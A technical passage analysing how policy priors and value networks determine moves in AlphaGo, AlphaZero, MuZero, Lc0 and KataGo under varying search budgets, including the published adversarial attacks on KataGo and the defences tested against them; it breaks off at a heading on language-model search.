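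The two targets also differ in quantity. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the policy target is available after each search, but the value target is available only when the game ends. A 200-move game provides 200 visit distributions but only one result. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this scarcity can slow the value network's learning and so delay improvements to the policy, because search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough.

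Some programs take the value target from the search instead of the game's result. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes a target that averages the root moves' search values, weighted by the policy that the search produced. The value network learns directly from Q, including whatever the deeper priors contributed to it. In a search with 200 visits to M, M would contribute −0.47 to the target if X had a prior of 0.60 and −0.10 if X had a prior of 0.01.

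Grill and colleagues describe search and learning in AlphaZero as entangled. Changing the selection formula alters the visit counts and therefore the policy network's training target. Retraining a system with a larger c, for example, changes both the policy network and the search. To measure the effect of c on the search alone, one has to keep the trained network fixed.

In AlphaGo Zero, the policy and value outputs share most of one network, so further training on one target can also change the other output. Silver and colleagues compared this design with two separate networks trained on the same games. Sharing slightly reduced the accuracy of move predictions, but it reduced the value error and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation and partly to the shared layers having to serve both purposes.

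### AlphaGo's separately trained networks

The networks were easier to tell apart in the 2016 version of AlphaGo, because Silver and colleagues trained them in separate stages. They first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved a copy of it by self-play without tree search, rewarding the copy only for winning. The copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original when both played without search.

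The value network was trained last. It was first trained on complete human games, but it memorised their results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a complete game provides little independent information. The replacement training set used one position from each of 30 million new games. In each game, the human-trained policy played the opening moves, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play policy then played both sides to the end. The position after the random move was paired with the final result as a training example. This reduced the error on new positions to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training set.

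This value network therefore predicted the outcome of the game if the self-play policy finished it without search. AlphaGo also mixed in the results of playouts by a much faster policy, which matched human moves only 24 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the main human-trained network. The search value thus depended on two policies besides the one that supplied the priors.

Silver and colleagues then tried both versions of each component inside the search:

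| Component | Derived from the human-trained policy | Derived from the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Better in search | Worse in search, though stronger alone |
| Value function | Worse in search | Better in search |

"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" presumes that the human-trained prior worked better because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. By the first-visit formula, if this concentration cuts a good alternative's prior from 0.10 to 0.01, the search needs about a hundred times as many visits before it first tries that move. The prior also had unusually strong influence in AlphaGo because the exploration constant was 5. On the same value scale, this makes the crossover budgets 16 times as large as with c = 1.25.

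The value function serves a different purpose, which may explain why the stronger policy helped there. Silver and colleagues wanted to estimate the value under perfect play and used their strongest policy as the nearest available substitute. A weak policy loses from many winning positions, so the results of its games are a poor guide to what good play could achieve. Silver and colleagues give no win rates for either comparison, so the size of the two effects is unknown.

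The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program, including its search, and the team repeated this process several times. AlphaGo Zero extended this approach by also training the prior on the search's visit counts. These counts usually leave some probability on several moves, so they may preserve more of the variety that the search needs than the earlier self-play training, which rewarded only wins.

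## Testing which network decides the move in a trained system

Training mixes the influence of the two networks, so testing which one determines a finished system's moves requires keeping its weights fixed and varying the search. The experimenter first records which moves the prior and the value estimates favour as the search budget grows, then replaces one of the two with something uninformative and repeats the measurements. Each published experiment covers part of this test, and most measure playing strength instead of the moves chosen.

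### Recording the candidate moves

The test needs a fixed set of positions, preferably one from each of a thousand or more games, since positions from the same game resemble each other. With 1,000 independent positions, the standard error of any percentage is at most 1.6 points. For each position, record:

- the highest-prior move
- the one-step value move, found by running the value network on the position after every legal move and taking the best result for the player to move (if a move ends the game, use the actual result)
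- the visited move with the highest search value
- the most visited move

The highest-prior move and the one-step value move don't depend on the search, so they need recording only once. The other moves should be recorded after 1, 2, 4, 8 simulations and so on, up to the largest practical budget. One long search is enough, because its first 100 simulations are the same as a 100-simulation search, as long as features that depend on the remaining time, such as Lc0's smart pruning, are off. Root noise, random move choice and reuse of the previous move's tree should also be off.

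The next step is to plot how often the played move matches each candidate at each search budget. If the program plays the most visited move, it matches that candidate 100 percent of the time by definition, so that comparison is useful only for checking the log.

The overall percentages can mislead, because the prior and the value network often favour the same move. Only positions where they favour different moves can distinguish the two networks, so those positions need their own plot. Suppose the networks agree in 600 of 1,000 positions, and the program plays the shared move in 580 of those. In the other 400, it plays the highest-prior move 240 times, the one-step value move 100 times and a third move 60 times. Overall agreement is then 82 percent with the prior and 68 percent with the one-step value, which look similar. In the 400 positions where the networks disagree, the figures are 60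 percent and 25 percent.

| As the budget grows | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The program keeps playing the highest-prior move | The prior outweighs the value gaps at these budgets | The search values may favour the same move |
| It switches to the one-step value move | The value network overrules the prior | Evaluations further down the tree may support the same move |
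| It switches to a third move | Evaluations deeper in the tree decide | The cause may be the value network, the priors on replies or finished games |
| The most visited and highest-valued moves stay different | The value gap is too small for the budget or opened late | A high average from a few visits may be an error |

AlphaGo's match version searched longer when the last of these patterns appeared. In the earlier three-move example, the pattern would last from the fourth simulation until A and C are tied after 96. This pattern can't reveal a good move that the search hasn't tried, because an unvisited move has no search value to compare.

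### Replacing the prior or the value

Agreement doesn't establish cause, so the second stage changes one input at a time and counts how many moves change.

Making the prior uniform at the root only tests whether the policy network's preference among the legal moves decided the choice. For a single position, swapping the priors of the two leading moves and searching again is enough. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, c = 1.25, 800 visits and a value gap of 0.02, the swap changes the move played, so the prior decided the original choice. With a gap of 0.1, the program plays the higher-valued move both times.

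Replacing the priors below the root with a uniform prior tests the policy network's influence on the search values. In the earlier example with M and B, the prior on the opponent's reply determined the choice, and a test that changed only the root priors would not have detected that effect.

Making the prior uniform at every node combines these two effects and also makes the search much shallower. With 30 legal moves of similar value and 800 simulations, each root move gets about 27 visits, less than one for each possible reply. So if this version plays weaker, that doesn't show that the root prior was choosing the moves.

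The simplest replacement for the value network is a constant output of 0. If the first-play value is also 0, all moves have equal search values until the search reaches a finished game, so visits follow the priors and the program plays the highest-prior move at any budget. If it plays a different move, the results of finished games must have changed the choice. This test shows how much finished games contribute, but not whether a slightly worse value network would have led to a different move. Substituting an earlier version of the value network is a better test of that.

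### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues tested several reduced versions of the 2016 AlphaGo in a tournament, with five seconds per move on one machine. The versions without the policy network used a simpler policy based on local stone patterns, so they still had a prior.

| Prior | Evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Playouts only | 2,416 |
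| Policy network | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Stone patterns | Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Stone patterns | Value network only | 1,655 |
| Stone patterns | Playouts only | 1,457 |
| Policy network | None, no search | 1,517 |

The version with mixed evaluation won at least 95 percent of its games against each of the others. Removing the policy network lowered the rating by 813 points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. These drops don't show that the value estimate matters less than the prior, because the playouts still evaluated positions without the value network, and no version searched without any evaluation.

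How much each part contributes also depends on which other parts the search uses. The policy network added 959 points to a search that used only playouts and 522 to one that used only the value network. Removing one part therefore can't measure its share of the total strength.

The version with both kinds of evaluation but no policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network playing alone. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 96 percent, but the version won only 52 percent of their games, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 67 percent. An Elo rating summarises results against many opponents, so two versions that matter to the question should also play each other directly.

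Silver and colleagues also replaced the policy network with weaker ones that ran at the same speed. The standard network used 48 kinds of input and predicted 55.4 percent of expert moves. The table shows how often the weaker networks beat it, first without search and then as the prior in AlphaGo's search.

| Kinds of input | Expert moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|
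| 20 | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 12 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |

The results with search were not much closer to 50 percent than the results without it, so the quality of the prior still mattered about as much at this budget. They should have been much closer if search had largely overridden the prior. The experiment can't separate the prior's effect on the root choice from its effect deeper in the tree.

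A test should fix the number of simulations instead of the time, so that differences in network speed don't affect the result. One slower network, which averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69 percent of games without search. With search it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 4.8 and AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions.

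### Policy and value alone in chess

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares three ways of using the same trained chess program: the policy network alone, the value network alone, and both networks with 400 simulations. The value-only player looks one move ahead and picks the move that leads to the position with the best value estimate.

| Program and measure | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
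|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Lc0, tournament Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Lc0, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

In both programs, the value network chose better moves than the policy network. The comparison somewhat favours the value network, because it evaluates the position after every legal move (about 35 in a typical chess position), while the policy network runs once.

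Choosing moves by one-step value instead of by policy accounts for 31 percent of AlphaZero's total Elo gain from search and 22 percent of Lc0's. On puzzles, it accounts for about two thirds of the gain in both programs. Puzzle positions usually have one clearly best move, often an unexpected one, so a test that used only puzzles would overstate how often the value network overrides the prior in ordinary games.

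The gain also depends on the opponents. In the study's tournament, 400 simulations raised Lc0's rating by 566 points over its policy network alone. Against other programs on the chess site Lichess, the gain was 396 points.

The Lc0 network in this test was T82. The study describes it as convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies it as a 15-layer transformer. That paper also argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead computed inside the network. A policy network playing without tree search may therefore still do something like search internally.

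Newer networks play better without search than older ones do. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Lc0's BT4 network as grandmaster-level when it uses only its policy output. In the study's match, BT4 won all five games against one human rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player rated only 200 points above that opponent would win all five about a quarter of the time.

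*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Lc0 with search a rating of 3,444 on a computer chess rating list in April 2026, and a search-free transformer from Google DeepMind a rating of 2,895 in blitz games on Lichess. The difference between these ratings does not measure the benefit of search, because the networks, opponents and time limits all differ. The DeepMind model also chooses its moves with a learned value function, so its rating reflects the strength of value predictions without tree search, not the strength of a policy prior.

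A strong policy network makes the agreement test harder to interpret. *Chessformer* (2026) trained its networks on games in which Lc0 searched 600 positions per move. A search of a few hundred simulations will often agree with such a network's prior, because the prior already reflects the results of similar searches. *Chessformer* also found in early experiments that networks trained on games from different kinds of network reached nearly the same strength, which suggests that the strength of the search behind the games matters more than the network guiding it. Seeing the value estimate override such a prior requires budgets well above the training budget, or positions unlike those in the training games.

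### Value estimates without a prior in MuZero

The value network's advantage in chess doesn't carry over to every system. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which expands every move regardless of its prior. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has five actions per position, so a search with five simulations evaluates the result of each action and plays the one with the highest value, which is again the one-step value move. This search did much worse than the policy network alone, even when the agents used the game's real rules instead of MuZero's learned model.

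Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network is less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. Breadth-first search evaluates all of these actions, so a single overestimate can lead it to choose a bad one. PUCT seldom visits them because the prior gives them low probability, so the prior also protects the search from some of the value network's errors.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) ran the uniform-prior test. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared search using the learned prior with search using a uniform one across a range of simulation counts. To isolate MuZero's learned model of the game, they replaced the value network's outputs with random playouts inside that model.

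With a uniform prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, it beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never outperformed the policy.

The theory predicts that the difference between searches with a learned prior and searches with a uniform prior should fade as the budget grows. The gap shrank quickly when the search used the real game, but not when it used the learned model, because the uniform search kept visiting action sequences that the model predicted badly. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also measured how far the visit distribution was from the prior. Searches with the learned prior stayed closer to it and had smaller errors in predicted values.

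Removing the prior can weaken play by making the search's value estimates worse, even though the value network is unchanged. One way to check is to log the search values of the same moves in both versions. If the values differ substantially, the prior was affecting more than the allocation of visits.

### Playing strength as the budget grows

A curve of strength against simulations is the most common measurement and the easiest to misread. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that search raised AlphaGo Zero from 3,055 to 5,185 Elo. Even without search, its network was close to the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which reached 3,144 with search on 176 GPUs. The experiment did not test a uniform prior or a constant value, so the gain from search could have come from the value network's outputs, priors that directed the search to the right replies, finished games reached during the search, or all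 three together.

More recent curves have the same limit but give more detail at small budgets. In 2026, Muppidi and colleagues varied the number of simulations for agents playing Hex on an 11×11 board and Go on a 9×9 board. Each score is an average against the same program at other budgets, where 0.5 means an even result.

| Hex simulations | Score | Go simulations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.340 | 16 | 0.314 |
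| 8 | 0.422 | 32 | 0.506 |
| 32 | 0.495 | 64 | 0.704 |
| 128 | 0.710 | 96 | 0.782 |

In head-to-head Hex games, a search with 8 simulations scored 55 percent against one with 2, and 32 simulations scored 56 percent against 8. The next fourfold increase had a much larger effect, with 128 simulations scoring 69 percent against 32. These results are consistent with the prior determining most moves at the small budgets. An 8-simulation search can try at most 8 of the 121 possible moves on an empty board, and even at 32 visits only a large value gap can overturn a confident prior. But deeper search also improves the value estimates themselves, so identifying when control shifted requires recording the moves as well as the scores.

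In Go, the improvement was steady at first and then slowed. The version with 64 simulations scored 71 percent against the one with 32, and the version with 96 scored 60 percent against the one with 64. The last step increased the budget by only half, so a smaller gain was likely in any case.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reported in 2019 that MuZero's performance scaled very differently with search in Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero at thinking times of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, its performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well with one simulation, where the policy network alone chooses the action.

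Hamrick and colleagues found the same in most of their eight tasks, which included Atari games, Sokoban, robot control and 9×9 Go. They compared versions that used search at different stages, scoring each on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the full system. The percentages are medians across the tasks.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Strength |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, only one step of look-ahead to set training targets | 46.7% |
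| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Setting the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy network therefore already provided most of the benefit of search. An agreement test on the finished system would show that the prior determined nearly all the moves. In Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum), however, search in the final test helped a great deal.

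Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents with larger search budgets on the seven tasks other than Go. Search at the usual budget, between 10 and 50 simulations, beat no search by 7.4 percentage points, but the median result at 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the result at the usual budget. Replacing the learned model with the real game reversed the decline but added only about 2 points over the usual budget. They also tested agents in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, on mazes unlike those in training. With the learned model, performance rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply, while with the real game it began to fall only at 3,125.

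Some published curves also vary the budget used in training. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* compared standard MuZero with a version that used the exact best distribution for searching, acting and training. On Ms Pacman, both were weaker with 5 simulations than with 50, but standard MuZero's performance dropped much more. The two performed similarly from about 24 simulations upward. On Cheetah Run, a simulated running task with 30 effective actions, standard MuZero again depended heavily on the budget, while the modified version did well with 4, 12 and 50 simulations.

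Every point on these curves comes from a separately trained network. At 5 simulations on Ms Pacman, most of the improvement came from using the exact distribution as the training target, since a handful of visits gives a very coarse target. Poor performance at small budgets is therefore partly due to the weaker policy network that coarse targets produce. Grill and colleagues showed how much search a system needs to learn well, rather than how a fixed network's choices change with more simulations.

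### Measuring disagreement between policy and value

If the prior and the value network nearly always favour the same move, it matters little which one decides the move. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how far the two differ in AlphaZero agents trained on small games. They converted the one-step values into probabilities proportional to exp(value) and calculated the KL divergence between the search's visit shares and these probabilities. The average divergence was 1.41 in noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four.

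These averages come from unusual positions, not ordinary play. Grupen and colleagues found the positions by having the agents play 100,000 matches against themselves using the move that the search ranked lowest. They kept only endgame positions where the value network was badly wrong, 10,241 in the first game and 52,768 in the second. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, where confusing a certain win with a certain loss gives 4.

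The measure can also be well above zero when the search and the value network agree. Values run from −1 to 1, so exp(value) can make a winning move at most 7.4 times as likely as a losing one. Suppose a Connect Four position has seven legal moves, only one of which wins while the others lose, and the value network rates them all perfectly. The winning move gets a probability of only 55 percent. If the search puts all its visits on that move, the divergence is 0.59, although the search and the value network favor the same move. If all seven moves win and the search settles on one, the divergence is 1.95.

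This may explain an odd result in ordinary noughts and crosses, where Grupen and colleagues could check every position. An agent trained from random starting positions had far more accurate values than standard AlphaZero but higher measured disagreement. They concluded that accurate values don't guarantee consistency with the policy. An agent with perfect values would also score badly on this measure if its search always settled on one move.

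The proposed remedy was to make the agent sometimes choose its training moves from the one-step values instead of the search. Together with extra training on rotated and reflected positions, this reduced the divergence to 0.327 in the 4×4 game and 0.425 in Connect Four. The value errors also fell by about half, so at least part of the improvement was real.

The ordinary noughts and crosses agent played optimally with search even though its value network confidently predicted a loss in some won positions. Such an error doesn't necessarily affect the choice of move. If the value network underrates every move in a position by 0.5, the gaps between them stay the same, and so does the crossover budget. Control depends on whether the value network ranks the moves differently from the prior, and by how much. Counting contested positions measures how often the two disagree, and recording the value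 gap between the two favoured moves separates serious conflicts from near-ties.

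## Checking whether more search follows errors in the value network

A longer search gives the value estimates, including their errors, more influence on the choice of move. If the value network overrates a move with a low prior, a large search may play a move that a small one might never try. More search can also correct the error by reaching positions that the network judges correctly. The outcome depends mainly on whether the error disappears within a few moves.

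### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose every move in a position is worth 0 and the value network's errors on the moves are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The move with the highest estimate probably has a large positive error. With two moves to compare, the higher estimate is 0.06 too high on average. With 30 moves, the highest estimate is 0.20 too high on average, and with 100 it is 0.25 too high.

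A larger budget makes the search compare more moves, because moves with lower priors get their first visits. Each extra move is another chance of a large overestimate. (Programs that pick the best of many language-model outputs with a learned scorer have the same problem.)

Averaging reduces the effect of the value network's errors, but only of errors that vary from one position to the next. If the evaluations after a move have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the average of 100 evaluations has a standard deviation of 0.02. But if a quarter of the variance is common to all those positions, perhaps because they contain the same misjudged group of stones, more search cannot bring the standard deviation of the average below 0.10.

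Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found both patterns in MuZero. They compared the values MuZero predicted through its learned model with the values the same network gave for the real positions. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive positions made the error much smaller than for a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, so the errors mostly had the same sign. This test can't detect a misjudgement that the network also makes when it sees the real position.

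*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) says one reason for AlphaZero to average value estimates is that their errors cancel. Conventional chess engines use minimax, which assumes the best move for each side and so carries the largest errors up to the root. But the advantage of averaging shrinks as the search budget grows, because PUCT's averages approach the minimax result.

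Extra visits go mainly to overrated moves, and they lower a move's estimated value if the network judges the later positions correctly. The overestimates that remain after a long search therefore tend to be those where the network misjudges the later positions too.

### An overvalued move at small and large budgets

Suppose a position has two moves, with c = 1.25 and a first-play value of 0. Move A has a prior of 0.99 and a true value of 0.10, which the network estimates correctly. Move Z has a prior of 0.01 and a true value of −0.50, but the network estimates it at 0.30.

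The search first tries Z on the 217th simulation. If every later evaluation of Z also returns 0.30, Z receives all the following simulations and has more visits than A from the 433rd onward. A search of 100 simulations therefore plays A, the better move, but a search of 800 gives Z 584 visits and plays it instead.

In the opposite case, only the first evaluation is wrong. The second simulation through Z reaches the opponent's reply and returns −0.50, so Z's average drops to −0.10. The search goes back to A and doesn't try Z a third time until about the 2,900th simulation.

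The next table adds two cases in between, in which the evaluations switch from 0.30 to −0.50 after 50 or 300 visits to Z.

| Evaluations of Z that are wrong | Visits to Z in 800 simulations | Budgets at which the program plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 2 | None |
| The first 50 | 63 | None |
| The first 300 | 355 | 433 to about 690 |
| All | 584 | 433 and above |

In the third case, the program plays well with 400 simulations, badly with 600 and well again with 800. A test at only two budgets could therefore suggest that more search helps, hurts or makes no difference.

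If the favourite move at each position takes half the visits, a 300-visit search follows the main line for about eight moves. So a value error that shows up after two or three moves should do little harm, provided the priors lead the search to the right replies. If the refutation has a low prior, a shallow error can last for as many visits as a deep one.

### Two attacks on KataGo

The clearest tests of persistent errors come from Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs, called adversaries, to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversaries learned two strategies, one of which failed once KataGo used a small amount of search.

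In the first, the adversary tricks KataGo into passing when the adversary is ahead under the scoring rules in use, then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network gave KataGo a winning chance above 99.5 percent after its last move, although KataGo won only 1.2 percent of them.

Searching one move further removes this error, because trying the adversary's pass ends the game and gives the actual result. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15 percent of games. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 percent of games at 8 visits, but 8 percent at 16 visits. At 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

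The second strategy, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. Training this adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
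| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The standard error of the last two rates is about 6 points, so they don't clearly differ, but the overall decline is real. In games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game. The prediction often reversed only one move before the capture.

More search therefore reduced this error, but very slowly. The policy network alone already lost every game, so the results don't show search making a good policy worse. The adversary had also trained only against budgets of up to 131,072 visits, so part of the decline may come from facing budgets it hadn't trained against.

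To separate these explanations, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search with larger budgets. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. The positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits.

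The fully trained adversary set deeper traps than the earlier one. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

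Distance alone doesn't explain these failures. In one of the earlier positions, the capture was only three moves away, yet KataGo chose the wrong move with a million visits and found the right one at 2.5 million. A million-visit search normally looks much further than three moves ahead, so this one must have given the refuting line few visits or misjudged the positions along it. We can't determine which from the final choice of move.

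### Defences and larger budgets

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The team then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

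| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% |

The transformer version lost 78 percent of its games at 65,536 visits, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. The self-play training that all these programs share remains a likely cause. Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it, so retraining had corrected the network's evaluation of particular positions but not of cyclic groups in general.

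Some of the new attacks depended on a small search budget. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round training in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but an adversary from the same training run won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. A test only at 512 visits would have made this weakness look worse than the one in the table, which persists at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how fast a program's win rate against a given opponent rises with its search budget. They compare this with how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose budget stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the opponent than against the copy, the opponent is exploiting a weakness that search doesn't easily correct. None of the defended programs did well on this measure against the strongest adversaries.

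### How the prior protects MuZero from its model

In Go, the policy and value networks had the same blind spot. In MuZero, the prior can keep the search away from errors, because the learned model is most accurate for the moves the program usually plays.

He and colleagues tested this by listing every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. For each sequence, they compared the total reward predicted by the model with the real reward. The less likely the trained program was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the program's choices became less varied and its data covered fewer alternatives.

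They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the program's behaviour at another. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better behaviour. A search using such a model can fail to identify an improvement even when it tries the right actions.

The prior is trained on the same searches that choose the training moves, so a high prior usually means the model had plenty of relevant training data. As the prior weight falls, the search visits more positions for which the model had little data. The uniform-prior searches described earlier did badly in the learned model for the same reason.

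Those measurements concern predicted rewards, but value networks show the same weakness. In noughts and crosses, Grupen and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value errors were larger for positions that training had visited rarely or never. Trudeau and Bowling attribute the gap in coverage to self-play, because every game starts from the initial position and AlphaZero picks moves at random only near the start. As a result, training includes few unusual positions from late in a game.

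### When more simulations lower the score

Extra search helped too little in the Go experiments, and in several single-player games it made the results worse. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on Go and Gomoku with 16 simulations per move and on three Atari games with 18, then tested the finished networks with many more. Play kept improving in Go and Gomoku, and the Pong score stayed at its maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations.

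They suggest that errors in the learned model accumulate as the tree gets deeper. MuZero learns to predict only five steps ahead, and when they reconstructed screens from predictions well past that point, the images were blurred or wrong, especially for small moving objects. Predicted board positions stayed more accurate. The explanation fits the difference between the games, but they didn't repeat the large searches with a perfect model.

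Hamrick and colleagues found a median drop of 4.7 points at 625 simulations, but results varied widely by task. With more search, performance fell in Minipacman, improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, and showed no overall trend in the rest. When they replaced the model with the real game, the Ms. Pacman score at 625 simulations more than doubled. Part of that gain may come from information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

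A perfect model didn't completely remove the problem, since results in unfamiliar Minipacman mazes still fell once the search budget was large enough. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to errors in the value network and the prior. They consider it the same effect that made breadth-first search perform so badly, but milder because PUCT's prior kept most simulations close to familiar play.

### Mazes that change after training

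Researchers can deliberately create value errors by changing the task after training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero on an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with one gap, and then moved the gaps. The search used the new maze's rules, but the networks had been trained on the old maze, so both the prior and the value network favoured routes through gaps that no longer existed.

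When both gaps switched sides, standard AlphaZero failed even with the largest budgets in the test. Removing the prior helped in some of the milder changes but still left the program far behind a modified search with three changes:

- It sets c to 0, so the search follows its value estimates alone.
- It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each move instead of starting again.
- It blocks any path that returns to a square it has already visited.

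This version solved every maze, even with small budgets. The search has no exploration bonus and relies entirely on the value network, but it succeeds because the blocked loops force it onto new squares, where it finds the wall's real gap or the goal.

Without the third change, the loop rule, the search keeps walking into the wall. The only penalty is delay, with each wasted step multiplying the eventual reward by 0.95. If the value network rates the square in front of a closed gap at 0.9 and another route is worth 0.5, a simulated path must contain 12 wasted steps in a row before its value falls below 0.5. In the paper's tests, removing the loop rule brought the score close to zero at every budget, and one search of 512 positions never got past the obstacle. Removing either of the other changes did less damage, particularly at large budgets.

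The prior weight was therefore not the main cause of failure here. Searches failed at both high and low c if they kept returning to the same misjudged squares. The mazes are tiny, have no opponent or chance, and make exact repetition easy to detect. In larger problems, it may be much harder to tell which paths merely repeat an error.

### Warning signs

When the program plays a move with a low prior, that move needs the closest checking. Suppose one in a hundred low-prior moves is the best, and the value network overrates one in twenty of the others enough for the program to play them. Then about five out of six low-prior moves that the program plays are mistakes. Search did far better than this in the endgames that Haque and colleagues checked. It removed almost all the errors, so overruling the prior was nearly always right when the result was at stake.

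One can estimate the proportion for a given system by grouping the played moves by prior and comparing each group's average search value with its average game result. If low-prior moves have an average search value of 0.3 but an average result of 0.1, their search values are 0.2 too high on average. With one move from each of 400 games, the standard error of the average result is at most 0.05. The opponents should include programs with different training, because a copy of the same program may overlook the same refutations.

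For each of these moves, it also helps to log the first evaluation, and then the search value every hundred simulations. In the example where Z's first 300 evaluations are wrong, Z's average has fallen from 0.30 to 0.21 by the 600th simulation, but the program would still play Z. After about a hundred more simulations, it would play A again. A large or growing difference between the first evaluation and the later average is a good reason to extend the search.

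A steady value is weaker evidence that the move is sound. If the network misjudges every position after Z in the same way, the average stays at 0.30. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high for most of the games it lost to the cyclic attack. Exposing such an error requires an outside check, such as a finished game, a solved position or an opponent that knows the refutation.

The most direct sign that more search is following errors in the value network is that results get worse as the budget rises. Matches between two budgets of the same network may not show this, since both sides share its errors. It is better to test each budget against the same varied opponents or on positions with known answers, using at least four or five budgets in case the results fall and then recover. If the program uses a learned model of the game, it helps to repeat the test with the real rules where possible.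 If the decline then disappears, the model caused it. Otherwise, the likely cause is the value network or the priors.

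## Applying the calculation to language-model search and its trained restraints

In language-model search, a position is a partly written proof, program or argument, and a move is the next piece of text, such as one line of the proof. There are too many possible moves to list, so the search samples a few from the model, and PUCT chooses only among those. Each position often gets only tens of visits.

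### Continuations the model doesn't propose

More search can't recover a continuation that was never sampled. With four samples at each position, a continuation that the model writes 5 percent of the time is missed in 81 percent of cases. If a solution needs three such continuations in a row, the tree contains it in about one search in 160.

### Setting priors for the sampled candidates

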